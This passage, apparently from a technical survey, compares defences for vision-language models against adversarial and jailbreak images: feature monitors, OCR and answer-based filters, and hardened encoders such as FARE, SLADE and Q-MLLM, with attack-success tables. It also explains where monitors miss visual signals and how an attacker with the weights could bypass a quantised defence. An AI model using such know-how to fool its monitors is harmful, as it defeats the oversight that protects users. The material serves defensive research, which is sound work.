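Customers of a closed model can't read the internal activations that a feature monitor needs. They can put a separate CLIP encoder in front of the model, but an attack optimised for the model's own encoder might be harder to detect from CLIP's features. SnapGuard needs only the screenshot, while JailGuard and MirrorCheck need only the model's answers.

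A feature monitor also needs new thresholds, and perhaps a new sparse autoencoder, when the encoder changes, whereas an OCR filter can stay as it is.

A model's design can leave no single obvious place for a monitor to read features. Qwen3-VL passes visual signals into several layers of its language model, so a monitor at the projector would miss some of them. The monitor would have to read all of those connections or move into the language model. A model with no separate encoder feeds image patches directly to the language model and may never process the image separately from the prompt. Filters avoid this problem because they work on the image before it enters the model.

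Published results for deployed systems don't show which approach works better. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra doesn't separate images from other content. The figures that VentureBeat cites for Claude Opus 4.6 are more relevant, because the model was working through a graphical interface, but they give only the combined effect of the extra safeguards, not how much any check on the image contributed.

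### Hardening the encoder instead

Developers can also try to make detection unnecessary by training the encoder on attacked images. FARE, a widely used version of CLIP, learns to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding as the original encoder f₀ gives the clean one. For each training image x, it minimises

max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖², over all perturbations δ within the budget.

The new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model because its embeddings stay close to CLIP's. TeCoA, an earlier method, trains on labelled images instead. In *SLADE*, Hossain and Imteaj aim to keep the features of individual image regions stable as well as those of the whole image.

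The next table shows LLaVA-13B's scores with each encoder before and after an untargeted attack with a budget of 4/255, the budget used in training. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and OKVQA is a set of questions about pictures.

| Encoder | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, attacked | OKVQA, clean | OKVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 125.9 | 17.5 | 61.3% | 6.0% |
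| TeCoA | 115.3 | 80.6 | 54.3% | 37.3% |
| FARE | 124.4 | 90.5 | 55.5% | 40.8% |
| SLADE | 126.3 | 96.3 | 62.6% | 44.5% |

Targeted attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the model output a chosen sentence, were even less successful against FARE and SLADE. At the same budget and with 20,000 steps, none of the attempts worked on either encoder, while all 20 worked on CLIP.

Accuracy on clean images falls mainly when the encoder classifies images by itself. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 88.0% with CLIP to 76.7% with SLADE and 71.3% with FARE. On satellite images, it fell from 51.3% to about 24% with both. The protection also weakens when perturbations are larger than those used in training. At 8/255, accuracy at recognising car models fell from 65.5% to 12.0% with FARE and from 63.8% to 13.3% with SLADE.

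Stable descriptions don't guarantee safe answers. Hossain and Imteaj tested LLaVA-13B on jailbreak images optimised on MiniGPT-4 with a budget of 16/255. With ordinary CLIP, 43% of the answers were harmful in some way. JailGuard and DiffPure each reduced this to 38%, TeCoA to 36% and SLADE to 34%, while FARE raised it to 48%. FARE made almost no difference to the average over seven measures of harm, which they report as 21.0% with FARE and 20.8% for the undefended model. The seven figures they give for the undefended model actually average 21.4%. The comparison includes no detector that reads the encoder's features.

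Q-MLLM, by Zhao and colleagues, changes the encoder's output more drastically. It replaces each patch vector with the nearest of 16,000 stored vectors, so a small shift in the features often doesn't change what the language model receives. It also replaces the vector for the whole image with the nearest of 128 others, and refuses to continue if that one mostly represents harmful images. This last step is a feature monitor built into the model. The defence stopped 98.4% of jailbreaks on average and 75.9% of openly harmful images, with 3.6% false positives. Q-MLLM scored 78.9% on a test for hallucinated objects, compared with 83.3% for LLaVA-1.5.

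Part of this robustness may exist because gradients are difficult to calculate through the choice of the nearest vector. Zhao and colleagues used an approximate gradient to train the stored vectors, and an attacker who has the weights could use the same approximation to optimise an image.

Hardening the encoder can also weaken a monitor, as it did with Malik and colleagues' noise test. A defender who switches to a hardened encoder would have to retest the monitor on the attacks that still work.
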